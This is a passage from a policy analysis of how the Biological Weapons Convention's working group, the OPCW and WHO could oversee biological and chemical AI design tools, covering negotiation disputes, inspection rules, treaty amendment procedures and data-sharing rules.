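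The group had fifteen meeting days a year and hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. When the seventh session closed that December, delegates were just starting on page 21 of a 29-page draft, according to CBW Events. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, called an extra session for February 2026.

The October 2025 draft does not mention artificial intelligence, which falls under its category of "emerging and converging technologies". States are encouraged to stay vigilant about these technologies, share their views and try to spot risks early. The closest the draft comes to a rule for developers is a paragraph on the national measures states need to prevent the misuse of biology arising from such technologies, and governments are to take their own circumstances into account. A government that already regulates genome models could cite this paragraph in support, but a government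 that does nothing could probably accept it without changing its policy.

The draft also encourages voluntary codes of conduct for scientists, and negotiators disagree over how it should refer to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of ten principles for such codes. The guidelines would be non-binding whichever wording they choose. Tianjin University in China, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of the world's science academies, completed them in 2021. Under the guidelines, researchers and institutions should consider misuse throughout their work, which would suit a university group deciding whether to publish a protein model. In the October draft, states would "welcome" the guidelines. By August 2026, China was defending "acknowledge" as the weakest word it could accept, Iran preferred "take note", and the United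 States wanted to delete the sentence.

### The proposed science mechanism

The science and technology mechanism is the part of the draft most relevant to AI tools. Negotiators have changed some details since the October 2025 draft, but it remains a good guide to the mechanism's design, which has three layers.

| Body | Members | Meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each member state that nominates one | Four days a year | A broad annual review |
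| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Two meetings a year of three days each | An annual report with findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working group | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | As the task requires | A report on one narrow question |

The large Review Group is meant to keep any country from feeling shut out. It would discuss the year's topics first and pass its review to the smaller Reporting Committee, which would go over the same topics and draw conclusions. If a question needed deeper study, the committee could recommend a temporary working group. All three bodies would adopt their reports by consensus, but the reports would include minority views. In August negotiators agreed that the Review Group would report to states every year and that each Review Conference would get a five-year compilation.

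Under the draft, the mechanism could only give advice. It would have no authority to make policy decisions, and its experts would have no power to demand a model from a developer or test one. Its two standing bodies would meet behind closed doors for a combined ten days a year to cover every subject from vaccines to gene editing. The next Review Conference would then decide whether to keep the mechanism.

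#### Choosing the experts

Governments would nominate the experts, who would serve as individuals, usually for three years. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls for an independent body that can bring in further expertise when needed. Under the draft, members would have to disclose conflicts of interest, and the mechanism's chair and vice-chairs could dismiss someone who broke the code of conduct. In August delegates asked what would happen if an expert hid a conflict, and whether the nominating state would share the blame. They did not settle either point. Guthrie, who has sat on advisory committees, thinks experts take these disclosures seriously because a false one could lose them future work.

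An expert on biological AI could have trouble getting onto the Reporting Committee. The draft lists research institutes, universities, biological companies and military organisations as sources of members, and gives preference to people who already know the Convention. A university specialist in protein models would qualify. Pure AI companies are not on the list, although a temporary working group could invite their staff. Members must also be citizens of a state that has joined the Convention. This excludes people with only Israeli citizenship, because Israel has neither signed nor joined it (draft report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025).

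Delegates have also had to work out how the committee could start. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) describes a proposal under which the mechanism's chair would compile a list of members for the Review Conference to approve as a package. The chair would have to be in office before the conference, but only the conference can create the mechanism. Guthrie suggests a one-off arrangement for the first round.

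The wording on geography and gender is still open, and the United States has wanted to remove it. At the last meeting of the August session, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Uganda's delegate said that his country has many outbreaks and that he would be shocked if experts discussed them without anyone from the places affected. The same argument could apply to AI tools, since the countries with the most to lose from an engineered outbreak are often not the ones where developers work.

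### How long an AI question would take

Under the draft, the mechanism would take about a year to report on a topic once it was assigned. Each Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the annual December meeting could assign specific topics within them. The Review Group would normally meet within 90 days of that meeting, and the Reporting Committee would meet twice later in the year. Both would report to the following December's meeting.

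If a laboratory published a new genome model in February 2029, a government that wanted advice on it would have to wait until December to get the topic assigned. The Review Group would discuss it by about March 2030, and the Reporting Committee's findings would reach states in December 2030, 22 months after the model came out. Depending on timing, the wait could range from about a year to nearly two.

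| Route | What has to happen first | When states get the report |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary working group | No state objects, and somebody provides the money | December 2029 at the earliest (10 months) |
| Topic within an existing theme | The December 2029 meeting assigns it | December 2030 (22 months) |
| Topic that needs a new theme | The 2032 Review Conference adopts the theme | 2033 (more than four years) |

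The temporary working group is the quickest route, but it would have to pass two "silence procedures", in which a written proposal goes to all member governments and passes if none objects by a deadline. One would approve the group and its task, and the other would approve the people on it. A single government could therefore block an inquiry into a model made by one of its own companies at either stage.

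If the 2027 Review Conference creates the mechanism, states are unlikely to receive even a first report before late 2028. The October draft's timetable is also too tight for the first year. It gives governments 60 days to nominate experts and requires a list of nominees 45 days before the Review Group meets. Together these periods take 105 days, but only 90 are available after the conference, so the invitations would have to go out early.

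A report that took 22 months would often describe a model that its developer had already replaced. The mechanism would be more useful for questions whose answers change more slowly, such as whether genome models as a class have begun to produce working designs far from anything in nature.

How states word the question will matter too. Guthrie warns that the wording does a great deal to shape the answer, though people who have never worked with science advice tend to imagine a straight line from question to answer. If states ask "Does AI increase biological risk?", they will probably get a list of benefits and dangers that every government could agree to. If they ask which kinds of model add something a weapons programme lacks, they are more likely to get an answer a regulator could use.

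In 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership held the only trial run so far of a scientific advisory body for the Convention, bringing together 38 experts from 32 countries with AI as the subject. AI was a sensible subject for testing the format because few topics need so many kinds of specialist. The trial is some evidence that a group of this size, somewhat larger than the proposed Reporting Committee, can be recruited from all over the world. It is weaker evidence about the Review Group, which could have as many as 190 members, and about how experts would behave once governments had nominated them and were waiting for the result.

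Until a mechanism exists, diplomats learn about AI mostly at side events. UNODA's programme for the August 2026 session included a crisis simulation about AI and an outbreak of unknown origin, and a 45-minute briefing by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. All three organisations are best known for general-purpose models, and the panel had no speaker from the smaller academic groups that build most specialised biological tools.

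### The August 2026 session

The ninth session met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. In his opening remarks, Meyer cited recent reports that AI had designed viruses not seen in nature. He said that closing the gap between such abilities and the world's capacity to govern them was "precisely why our work here matters". Delegates spent the first day withdrawing some of what they had agreed in private.

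The draft marked formally agreed text in green and informally agreed text in yellow. Meyer expected to turn the yellow passages green quickly, but a delegation objected to the first one and others followed. He ended the day early after telling everyone to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. The mood then improved. By the second morning, 90.6 percent of the text was green, and by the close of the session, 93.5 percent was green or yellow. Another 4.7 percent was disputed wording in brackets.

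These percentages measure the amount of text, but the hardest disagreements can be over a word or two. Governments have also accepted the green passages only provisionally, on the assumption that they will accept the whole report. If the report fails, they are not committed to any of the passages.

Two of the open disputes would directly affect how the mechanism handled AI. One is over consensus in the new bodies. On the last day, Russia insisted that a revised paragraph on the science mechanism go into the new draft entirely in brackets, because it saw the paragraph as tied to the consensus question. Germany wanted brackets around the words "by consensus". If experts had to agree on every finding, one of them could block a warning about a particular type of model. The October draft reduces that danger by providing for minority views to be included, so countries that want useful advice on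 AI have good reason to keep that provision.

The other dispute is over whether the annual December meetings should steer the new bodies between Review Conferences. Some delegations would let them, and others would leave that to different processes. If the meetings lost the power to assign topics and nothing replaced it, a new AI question might have to wait up to five years for the next Review Conference, unless a temporary working group took it on. Meyer set both disputes aside on the first day so that the rest of the work could proceed.

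On the second day he did the same with sanctions, which the negotiators call "unilateral coercive measures". Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biological equipment or knowledge to them, while exporting countries want to keep the final say. India and Norway led small-group talks, and by Friday delegates had agreed on a paragraph about limits on transfers by restating what earlier Review Conferences had said, though part of it remained unsettled. Delegates also disagreed over whether an advisory group "may", "should" or "will" report on cooperation between states. The United States wanted "may" and Iran wanted "will". The same dispute would arise over biological AI tools if a managed access scheme turned away users from a sanctioned country.

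The draft would refer verification to another working group, also open to all members, which would consider compulsory declarations, inspections, rapid investigations and a possible permanent organisation. In August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, and India wanted any system to treat all states equally. By the end of the session, almost all the details of what the new group would discuss were marked green.

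If states approve the new group, it would report to the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032, so a working inspection system is unlikely before then. That system might not cover AI developers, because the October draft requires every verification measure to relate clearly to a specific obligation in the Convention. Inspectors would therefore have a weak case for visiting a company that had only published a general scientific model.

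### What December can settle

The Working Group's tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, and the annual Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December. Neither had begun as of 4 December 2026. If the group resolves its remaining disputes during the session, its report goes to the 2027 Review Conference, which would still have to approve the new mechanisms. Meyer wants that conference to put some of the decisions into effect at once, to avoid starting another process that ends in 2032.

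Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December, but on his last working day in Geneva he warned delegates that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding" and that nobody would repeat it. Guthrie similarly writes that many states would not pay for four more years of talks after a failure, and that some delegates have begun to ask privately whether another forum would serve better. He also notes that the final compromises in such negotiations come only when time has nearly run out.

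Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons as disconnected from reality. The Working Group's record partly supports him. Its members have spent nearly four years on a text whose October 2025 version did not name AI, and they still disagree about whether a committee "may" or "will" report. But the science mechanism only requires states to agree to hear from experts about AI, not to agree to limit it, and they are quite close to doing so.

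### Using AI to verify the treaty

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the protocol talks in 2001. Trump did not explain in the speech how the system would work.

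The follow-up in Geneva was a lunchtime panel on AI tools for carrying out the Convention, which the United States and Germany held on 19 August 2026. According to the programme, the speakers would discuss practical uses for the near term, and further opportunities "once AI models are more mature" and better data became available. In the negotiations that week, American diplomats raised questions about legally binding verification. A panel discussion falls well short of a system that other governments could examine or join, and software that helps officials carry out a treaty does not necessarily verify compliance with it.

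AI could still be useful to the Convention. A language model could translate the declarations, compare each one with those of earlier years and look for laboratories that appear in scientific papers but not in the declarations. Other software could search trade records, satellite images and outbreak reports for anything that doesn't match the declarations. The Convention's four staff members cannot read all of that, so even a rough tool would help them decide where to look.

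Finding a violation is much harder, partly because violations are rare. Suppose a system watches 10,000 laboratories, five of which are doing forbidden work. If it catches 90 percent of those five and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others, it will produce about 100 false alarms and four or five correct flags, or roughly one correct flag in 23. Each flag would need to be investigated, and the Convention has no inspectors. There are also very few confirmed weapons programmes for a system to learn from, and about half the members provide no declaration to check against other evidence.

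States would also struggle to trust a model built by a rival. A government accused on the basis of an American model would want to know what data had gone into it and who could adjust it, and the United States would want to know the same about a Chinese or Russian model. States would probably have to build and test the system together, which would reopen the questions about access and secrecy that divided them in 2001.

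An AI-based verification system would check whether governments were keeping their promise not to make biological weapons. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not oversee biological AI tools, which would mean examining the models, deciding which are dangerous and setting conditions on who may use them. Verification might detect that a military laboratory had bought unusual equipment, but it would not help a university decide whether to publish the weights of a protein model. It also relies on trade and laboratory records, whereas oversight requires the model and people able to test it. A government could therefore consistently support the American idea and oppose every restriction on biological AI tools.

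## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for compulsory declarations, international inspectors and a permanent organisation, none of which negotiators in Geneva have agreed on for biological weapons. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs roughly 500 people to carry it out. For most of the OPCW's history, its largest task was disarmament. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said in a speech that this task ended in July 2023, when inspectors in the United States verified the destruction of the last declared stockpile (OPCW, 2024).

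The OPCW's remaining work is to monitor the chemical industry, investigate alleged attacks and deal with weapons that states failed to declare. Some of this work overlaps with biology, because many of the strongest known poisons come from living things.

### A new toxin and a modified virus

Like the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans items according to their purpose. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". A poison therefore counts whether it comes from a plant, an engineered microbe or a laboratory machine, and toxins fall under both treaties.

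Suppose two government laboratories are secretly working on weapons. The first uses a protein-design model to invent a toxin that doesn't exist in nature. The second uses a genome model to choose changes that would make a virus more dangerous. The first laboratory breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the toxin is new and no official list names it, because a protein is a chemical and the government is developing this one to hurt people.

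The second laboratory breaks only the Biological Weapons Convention. A virus does its damage by infecting cells and multiplying, so it isn't a toxic chemical, and the OPCW has no authority over it. If a laboratory engineered a bacterium to produce a toxin, the OPCW could deal with the toxin, but the bacterium would still fall under the Biological Weapons Convention.

States already bring toxin cases to the OPCW. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, says that Russia "highly likely" poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin first found in South American frogs. Russia has denied killing him. Epibatidine is not on any of the Convention's lists, but using it as a weapon still violates the Convention.

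The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't ban the design model itself, any more than the biological treaty does.

### Declarations and routine inspections

The Convention's lists, called schedules, don't define what is forbidden. They determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely visit.

| Schedule | What it contains | When a state must declare a site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents, and two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin | Nearly always, with an exemption for small research amounts |
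| 2 | Chemicals with some peaceful uses | Above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Above 30 tonnes a year |

States must also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, generally more than 200 tonnes a year. The OPCW gives two to five days' notice before a routine visit to an industrial plant, depending on the type of plant. The inspectors then compare the site with its declaration and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there.

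The first laboratory would escape all of this, because its toxin is on no schedule and a weapons programme might need only grams of it, far below the 200-tonne threshold. Even a listed toxin can go undeclared, since a laboratory may make up to 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine without telling the OPCW. The thresholds suit nerve agents and mustard gas, which armies stockpiled by the tonne, but they work poorly for toxins, because a very small quantity can be dangerous. The second laboratory would have nothing to declare to the OPCW.

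There are several thousand declared plants, too many for inspectors to visit each one often. Until the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW had long carried out 241 industry inspections a year. According to India (2025), the OPCW planned only 210 for 2026. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November, the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero welcomes a revised budget that would restore the number to 241 in 2027. Plants that handle the riskier chemicals get more frequent visits, so an ordinary plant may wait many years for one.

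According to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by an expert group that advises the organisation, about 90 states submit declarations, in six languages. Nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and staff type these declarations in by hand. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. As a result, the OPCW has trouble spotting even simple inconsistencies, such as an export of a listed chemical that the importing country never reported.

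### Challenge inspections and investigations of use

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection at any site in that country, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours. The biological treaty has no comparable procedure.

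In a challenge inspection over the new toxin, OPCW inspectors could interview staff, take samples, examine equipment and ask for records they considered relevant, which could include design files and orders for synthetic DNA. They would look for the toxin and for signs that the quantity or the work did not fit a medical or protective purpose. A file from a protein-design model might help show that someone had intended to make a poison.

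If the same team went to the second laboratory, it could check only whether the site contained toxic chemicals. It would have no authority to sample a freezer for viruses or to ask why a scientist had changed a genome. The accusing state would have to raise that complaint through consultations under the Biological Weapons Convention or take it to the Security Council.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear that a search that finds nothing would embarrass them, or that the accused would ask for one in return. The process is also slow. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the perimeter, so five days can pass between notice and entry. A laboratory can move a few grams of toxin in that time, though it may struggle to remove every trace.

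The OPCW has much more experience of investigating alleged attacks. Its inspectors took part in the UN mission to Syria in 2013, before Syria joined the Convention, and the organisation has since run its own investigations there. A team collects samples, seals them and sends them to at least two designated laboratories. These are national laboratories that have passed the OPCW's regular tests, which require them to identify chemicals in unknown samples.

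Most of these laboratories specialise in small synthetic molecules, and proteins need different methods. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Secretariat, therefore proposed a separate network for analysing biological toxins. By November 2026 the Executive Council had unanimously backed strengthening the capacity for this work, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The network would help in our first case, but not automatically, because chemists usually identify a substance by comparing its chemical signature with a library of known ones, which would not include a newly designed toxin. The OPCW report suggests using AI to predict the signatures of substances nobody has yet measured.

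If someone released the modified virus instead, the Secretary-General's Mechanism would be the route for an investigation.

### Votes, money and staff

The OPCW tries to decide by consensus but can vote when that fails, which sets it apart from the biological treaty's meetings. Each member has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting that has the final say. After a 24-hour pause for negotiation, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a substantive decision. The Executive Council needs two-thirds of its full membership, or 28 votes, to do the same.

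In 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Until then, its investigators could generally say that a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. In 2021, members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored them in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances" after the fall of the Assad government.

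A majority of member states could therefore adopt a programme on AI that a few states disliked, but it could not make those states cooperate. For example, Britain has accused Russia, a member, of poisoning Alexei Navalny, and years of votes, findings and condemnation have not settled the dispute over what Russia has done.

The OPCW (2025) budgeted €82.9 million for 2026, about 40 percent of it for verification. The total is more than fifty times the Biological Weapons Convention's budget, but it has to pay for inspections, investigations, a laboratory and training. India's *Agenda 10(e)* commends negotiators for bringing the 2026–2027 budget within "zero nominal growth", meaning no increase in cash terms, which is a cut after inflation.

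Donations pay for some of the more unusual missions. Britain says it has given £3.85 million to the OPCW's Syria fund since the Assad government fell. In March the OPCW asked for an extension to September 2027 to use European Union support for its investigative work (Council of the European Union, 2026). Overseeing AI tools would be a permanent job, but donors can stop paying for it at any time.

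### The working group on artificial intelligence

The OPCW has given AI more sustained attention than the biological treaty's members have. Its Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts who advise the Director-General, has discussed computing in chemistry for over a decade. In July 2024 Arias announced a temporary working group on AI, which ran from January to December 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and were drawn from the Board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. The group held three full meetings, two in The Hague and one in Shanghai, and heard 26 presentations.

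The group published its report in March 2026. Its 16 recommendations, which all the members agreed on, fall into five areas.

| Area | Recommendations | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | Follow AI developments and automated laboratories |
| Outreach and engagement | 4 | List vendors, work with developers and publishers, draw up signs of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process declarations, find anomalies and identify chemicals |
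| Readiness and training | 5 | Hire AI staff, build a secure chatbot, train inspectors in simulations |
| Capacity building | 2 | Train member states and pair advanced countries with less advanced ones |

About half of the recommendations deal with how the OPCW itself could use AI. The proposal on declarations is the most immediately practical. Software would turn handwritten and printed pages into searchable text and preserve the originals, while a human reviewer would make every decision. The group took the idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which runs similar tools on computers with no outside connection. A better database would help the OPCW check chemical declarations, but it wouldn't include information about AI developers, because the declarations don't cover them.

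#### What the group feared

The group was most concerned about retrosynthesis tools, which plan how to make a molecule by working backwards from it to simpler starting materials. This planning used to require years of experience. Some of the tools are free to download, and some online services don't check who their users are. The report also cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were related to known chemical weapons. Most of the molecules might prove impossible to make or less poisonous than predicted.

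Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for practical skill. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots at the company's site carry out the experiment. The report cites a RAND study that found 15 organisations offering this service. In self-driving laboratories, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last. A customer of these services may never order a suspicious chemical or suspicious equipment, so traditional monitoring of purchases would miss part of the activity.

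The group did not regard this as an immediate emergency. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) reports that the members who studied automation considered these systems still largely confined to research. Cost, safety and the difficulty of producing larger amounts still require considerable human expertise, particularly with toxic chemicals. This fits the evidence from biology, where physical work also remains the main obstacle.

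#### The proposals closest to oversight

The two monitoring recommendations would have the OPCW track AI and automated laboratories continuously, through staff assessments, expert meetings and exercises with real tools. They come closest to the scientific assessment function. The field changes a lot in a year, and the group argued that no single, time-limited study could be enough. An OPCW team could examine a new tool soon after its release, without waiting for all 193 members to agree on the question. That would be much faster than the science mechanism under negotiation in Geneva, although the team's findings would deal with chemistry.

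The group also wants the Secretariat to keep an up-to-date list of companies and projects that offer AI tools for planning synthesis, with special attention to those that anyone can use without verification. The Secretariat would tell these vendors about the Convention and encourage them to check users, filter hazardous requests and test their models before release. It currently has no such overview, and with a list it would at least know whom to contact. The list would need careful handling, because publicly identifying the platforms with the weakest checks would also help people who want to misuse them.

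The list covers synthesis-planning platforms and "related computational chemistry solutions", but it might not include a university's protein-design model, which could design a toxin that the Convention bans. The OPCW could add these models without changing its mandate, as long as it considered only their relevance to toxins. It would then need staff who could tell which of the many protein tools are relevant.

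The report also recommends developing a list of signs to help national authorities recognise AI misuse. Its examples include unusual patterns of requests, anonymous access for sensitive work, and interest in listed or highly toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. These signs could help a company that hosts a tool decide when to ask a customer for an explanation. But they would produce false alarms, because many honest chemists study toxic substances and some have commercial reasons to hide their work. They would also not help detect misuse of downloaded models.

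The hiring recommendation is the shortest and possibly the most important. Under it, the Secretariat would recruit people with AI expertise, including data scientists and software engineers, a step described as critical. Without them the OPCW could not judge a vendor's claims or keep the other lists current. The recommendation doesn't specify how many posts are needed or what they would cost. In a budget that doesn't grow, each new data scientist competes with inspectors for funding, and states have already spent two years arguing over 31 inspections.

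### Advice without authority

None of these proposals would give the OPCW power over a developer. The report states that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggests it could help fill the gap, for instance by contributing to certification standards for AI in chemistry. A company could decline to follow the standard, ignore the Secretariat's letter or refuse to say who uses its software, and the OPCW could not penalise it.

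Some members had wanted to explore more. At the September 2025 meeting, one subgroup discussed engaging with developers to watch for misuse and a governance framework under the Convention, with guardrails for high-risk systems such as models that generate new molecules. The final recommendations include the engagement with developers but no call for states to set binding guardrails. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, the Board's secretary and the group's vice-chair, describes the analysis as scientific and leaves political considerations to the Director-General and member states.

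Governments have so far responded in general terms. The Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025), delivered some months before the working group's report came out, welcomed the Board's attention to AI and described the technology as both useful for verification and open to misuse. Britain told the November 2026 Conference that the OPCW must anticipate changes in technology and not just react to them, and called for substantial reform of verification at the next Review Conference, in 2028. The British statement doesn't mention the report or propose any duty for AI developers.

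Arias created the group but has since left, and his successor, Director-General Dallafior, attended her first Executive Council meeting in October. She could start on several of the recommendations without a vote, because the Secretariat's existing job of keeping up with science allows it to hold workshops, write to vendors and follow the scientific literature. New posts need money from member states. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), which Arias gave in March, calls protecting the Convention's integrity the "joint responsibility" of states and the Secretariat. On AI, the Secretariat's staff can advise companies, but only governments can oblige them to act.

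Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would oversee toxin-design tools through domestic law. The Convention requires each member to criminalize what the treaty bans, and to make sure that people develop toxic chemicals on its territory only for permitted purposes. Each member also has a National Authority, an office that collects declarations from companies and accompanies inspectors. A National Authority could ask the makers of toxin-design tools to register or check their users, if its parliament gave it that power.

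### What extending the mandate would take

States could address biological AI tools to some extent by interpreting the Convention. The Conference can adopt a shared understanding of what the treaty means by vote. In 2021 it decided, by 85 votes to 10, that police may not spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system, a question the treaty had left unclear. It could similarly declare that designing a toxin on a computer for hostile purposes is already forbidden development, and that national laws should cover anyone who knowingly provides a model for that work. It could also encourage states to report voluntarily on their toxin-design tools.

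Such a declaration would make the law clearer, but it wouldn't lead to inspections of software companies. It also couldn't cover the modified virus without ignoring the word "chemical", and states that lost the vote would have good reason to reject the result.

Another option is to change the schedules, using the Convention's simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes. A state proposes a change, the Director-General evaluates it, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council is in favour and no member objects within 90 days, the change passes and normally takes effect 180 days later. The process can take about 14 months. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the Conference, which can still approve it by a two-thirds majority.

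Members have used this procedure for toxins and nerve agents. A change in 1999 made it easier to send tiny amounts of saxitoxin abroad for medical testing. After a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, states added four entries to Schedule 1. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

States could add the first laboratory's toxin to Schedule 1 in the same way, once they knew what it was. Listing it would trigger declarations and restrict transfers, but it would also make the toxin's identity public, and a design tool could produce another toxin long before the procedure ended. The working group says that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical agents may similarly fall outside the current controls, and it suggests that the OPCW use AI to look for them in advance. A broad entry covering a family of toxins might keep pace better,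 though it would also burden medical researchers who work on related proteins.

The Convention's simplified procedure for technical changes can't put an AI model on a schedule, because the schedules list chemicals. Supporters might try to add a software declaration form to the Convention's detailed verification rules and call it a technical change. Opponents could argue convincingly that imposing a duty on a new industry is a substantive change.

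The remaining option is a full amendment, which could in principle cover software, viruses or both. A third of the members, currently 65, must support holding an amendment conference. The amendment then needs yes votes from a majority of all members, at least 97, and no votes against. It takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Majority voting lets the OPCW act quickly, but it isn't enough to expand the mandate this way. A single state could block the amendment to protect its AI companies or to keep the OPCW out of biology.

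Reopening the text would also be risky for the Convention, because a conference called to discuss AI could attract proposals to weaken challenge inspections or remove the OPCW's power to identify attackers. Governments would probably prefer to leave viruses to the biological treaty, even though its institutions are weaker. A new agency built on the OPCW's model would avoid that risk but would need its own treaty.

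### Could inspectors do the same for software?

The OPCW is an attractive model for AI oversight because it has dealt with a similar problem for almost thirty years. Most of the companies it inspects make ordinary products with equipment that could also make weapons. They let foreign inspectors in because the rules limit what the inspectors may see and how they may use it. The OPCW keeps confidential data on isolated computers, and states accept technical results from its designated laboratories in other countries, which must pass a common test. An AI inspectorate would need all of these arrangements and could borrow them from the OPCW.

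Chemical inspection depends heavily on matter being difficult to hide. A factory's product and waste should roughly account for its raw materials. Reactors are large, and residues can remain in a pipe after somebody has cleaned it. Inspectors can also watch nerve agent burn and confirm how much has been destroyed, which is how the OPCW could state that declared stockpiles had reached zero.

A biological AI model has no equivalent of a chemical stockpile, so inspectors who watched a developer delete its weights would not know whether copies existed elsewhere. A challenge inspection can take five days to get inside a site, which would be enough time to move every file in the building. The OPCW also relies on tonnage thresholds to identify which plants matter. There is no good replacement for these thresholds, since computing power is an unreliable guide to a biological model's risk.

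Inspection would work better where an AI service depends on a physical site or a continuing operation. The clearest example is cloud laboratories, which store chemicals, keep records of orders and produce waste, so inspectors could compare what customers asked for with what the robots made. Inspectors would rarely visit these laboratories under present rules because the amounts of chemicals are too small, but states could in theory lower the thresholds for sites that let strangers run experiments remotely.

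Hosted models are a less certain case. Inspectors could check whether the company verified its users, send test requests to see whether the filters worked, and examine a sample of the access logs. They would be auditing safeguards rather than counting anything, much as a bank regulator audits controls against money laundering. The audit would be valid only for the copy on the inspected server. It could not rule out that an employee had taken the weights home, and it would have to be repeated whenever the developer changed the model.

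Inspectors could usefully check an open-weight model only before its release, by confirming that the developer had tested it and withheld it if the results were bad. After release, there is no particular site to visit. This matters more for the modified virus than for the new toxin, because the OPCW's inspectors have no authority to look for the virus. Someone who downloads a protein model must still make the toxin, and the OPCW has inspectors and laboratories that can look for it at a suspect site or in a victim's blood.

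## Health and biodiversity bodies and the rules on pathogen data

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, deals with the kind of viruses that OPCW inspectors have no authority to look for. It coordinates the response to epidemics and advises laboratories on safety, and its members are negotiating a system for sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Developers may later train biological AI tools on those sequences. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a conservation treaty, also has rules on genetic data, because much of the world's biodiversity is in poorer countries and many of the companies that profit from it are in richer ones.

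Biological AI tools need data, and both bodies affect who can get biological data and on what terms, although governments didn't create either one to control AI.

### What WHO can require

WHO's members meet each May as the World Health Assembly, and its constitution gives them three ways to make rules. They can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the treaty then binds the states that ratify it. They can pass regulations, which bind every member that doesn't opt out by a deadline. They can also make non-binding recommendations.

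The International Health Regulations are the most important of the binding rules and cover nearly every country. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and another 24 to notify WHO if it might become an international emergency. WHO can also ask about a rumour or a news report, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. These duties apply whatever the outbreak's origin, even if a laboratory accident or attack is suspected. Enforcement is weak because WHO can't send in a team without permission or fine a government that hides an outbreak.

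The Regulations become relevant to an AI tool only after it has contributed to a health event. Governments don't have to report a new genome model, because its release isn't a health event. If someone used the model to make a virus and released it, the Regulations would help WHO learn of the outbreak. Whether the virus was used as a weapon would be a matter for the UN's separate procedures for suspected attacks.

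Members could propose adding a rule on AI tools to the Regulations, but WHO's constitution limits regulations to five subjects. Four cover matters such as the naming of diseases and the purity and labelling of medicines. The other, procedures to prevent the international spread of disease, could perhaps cover a duty to report a dangerous model. A government opposed to such a duty would argue that software doesn't spread disease, and it could opt out anyway. A treaty would avoid the limit on subjects, but it would take years and bind only the states that joined it.

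### Guidance, a self-test and an expert group

Most of what WHO has produced on the misuse of biology is guidance. The main document, the 2022 *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, is voluntary. It covers preventing laboratory accidents, protecting dangerous materials from theft, and overseeing dual-use research, meaning research done for good reasons that someone could also use to cause harm. It includes checklists for governments, funders, universities, publishers and individual scientists. A university that followed it would ask how someone might misuse a protein model, both before starting the project and before publishing the weights.

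WHO has since turned the framework into a self-assessment, the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool, with one version for countries and another for institutions. According to UNIDIR, it takes users through a series of steps, gives them a risk score and identifies what they should do first. A health ministry with few specialists could use it to find out that its country has no law on dual-use research. Because countries assess themselves, a suspicious neighbour can't learn much from the score about whether they are keeping their promises. The tool also assesses how research is governed rather than AI models themselves.

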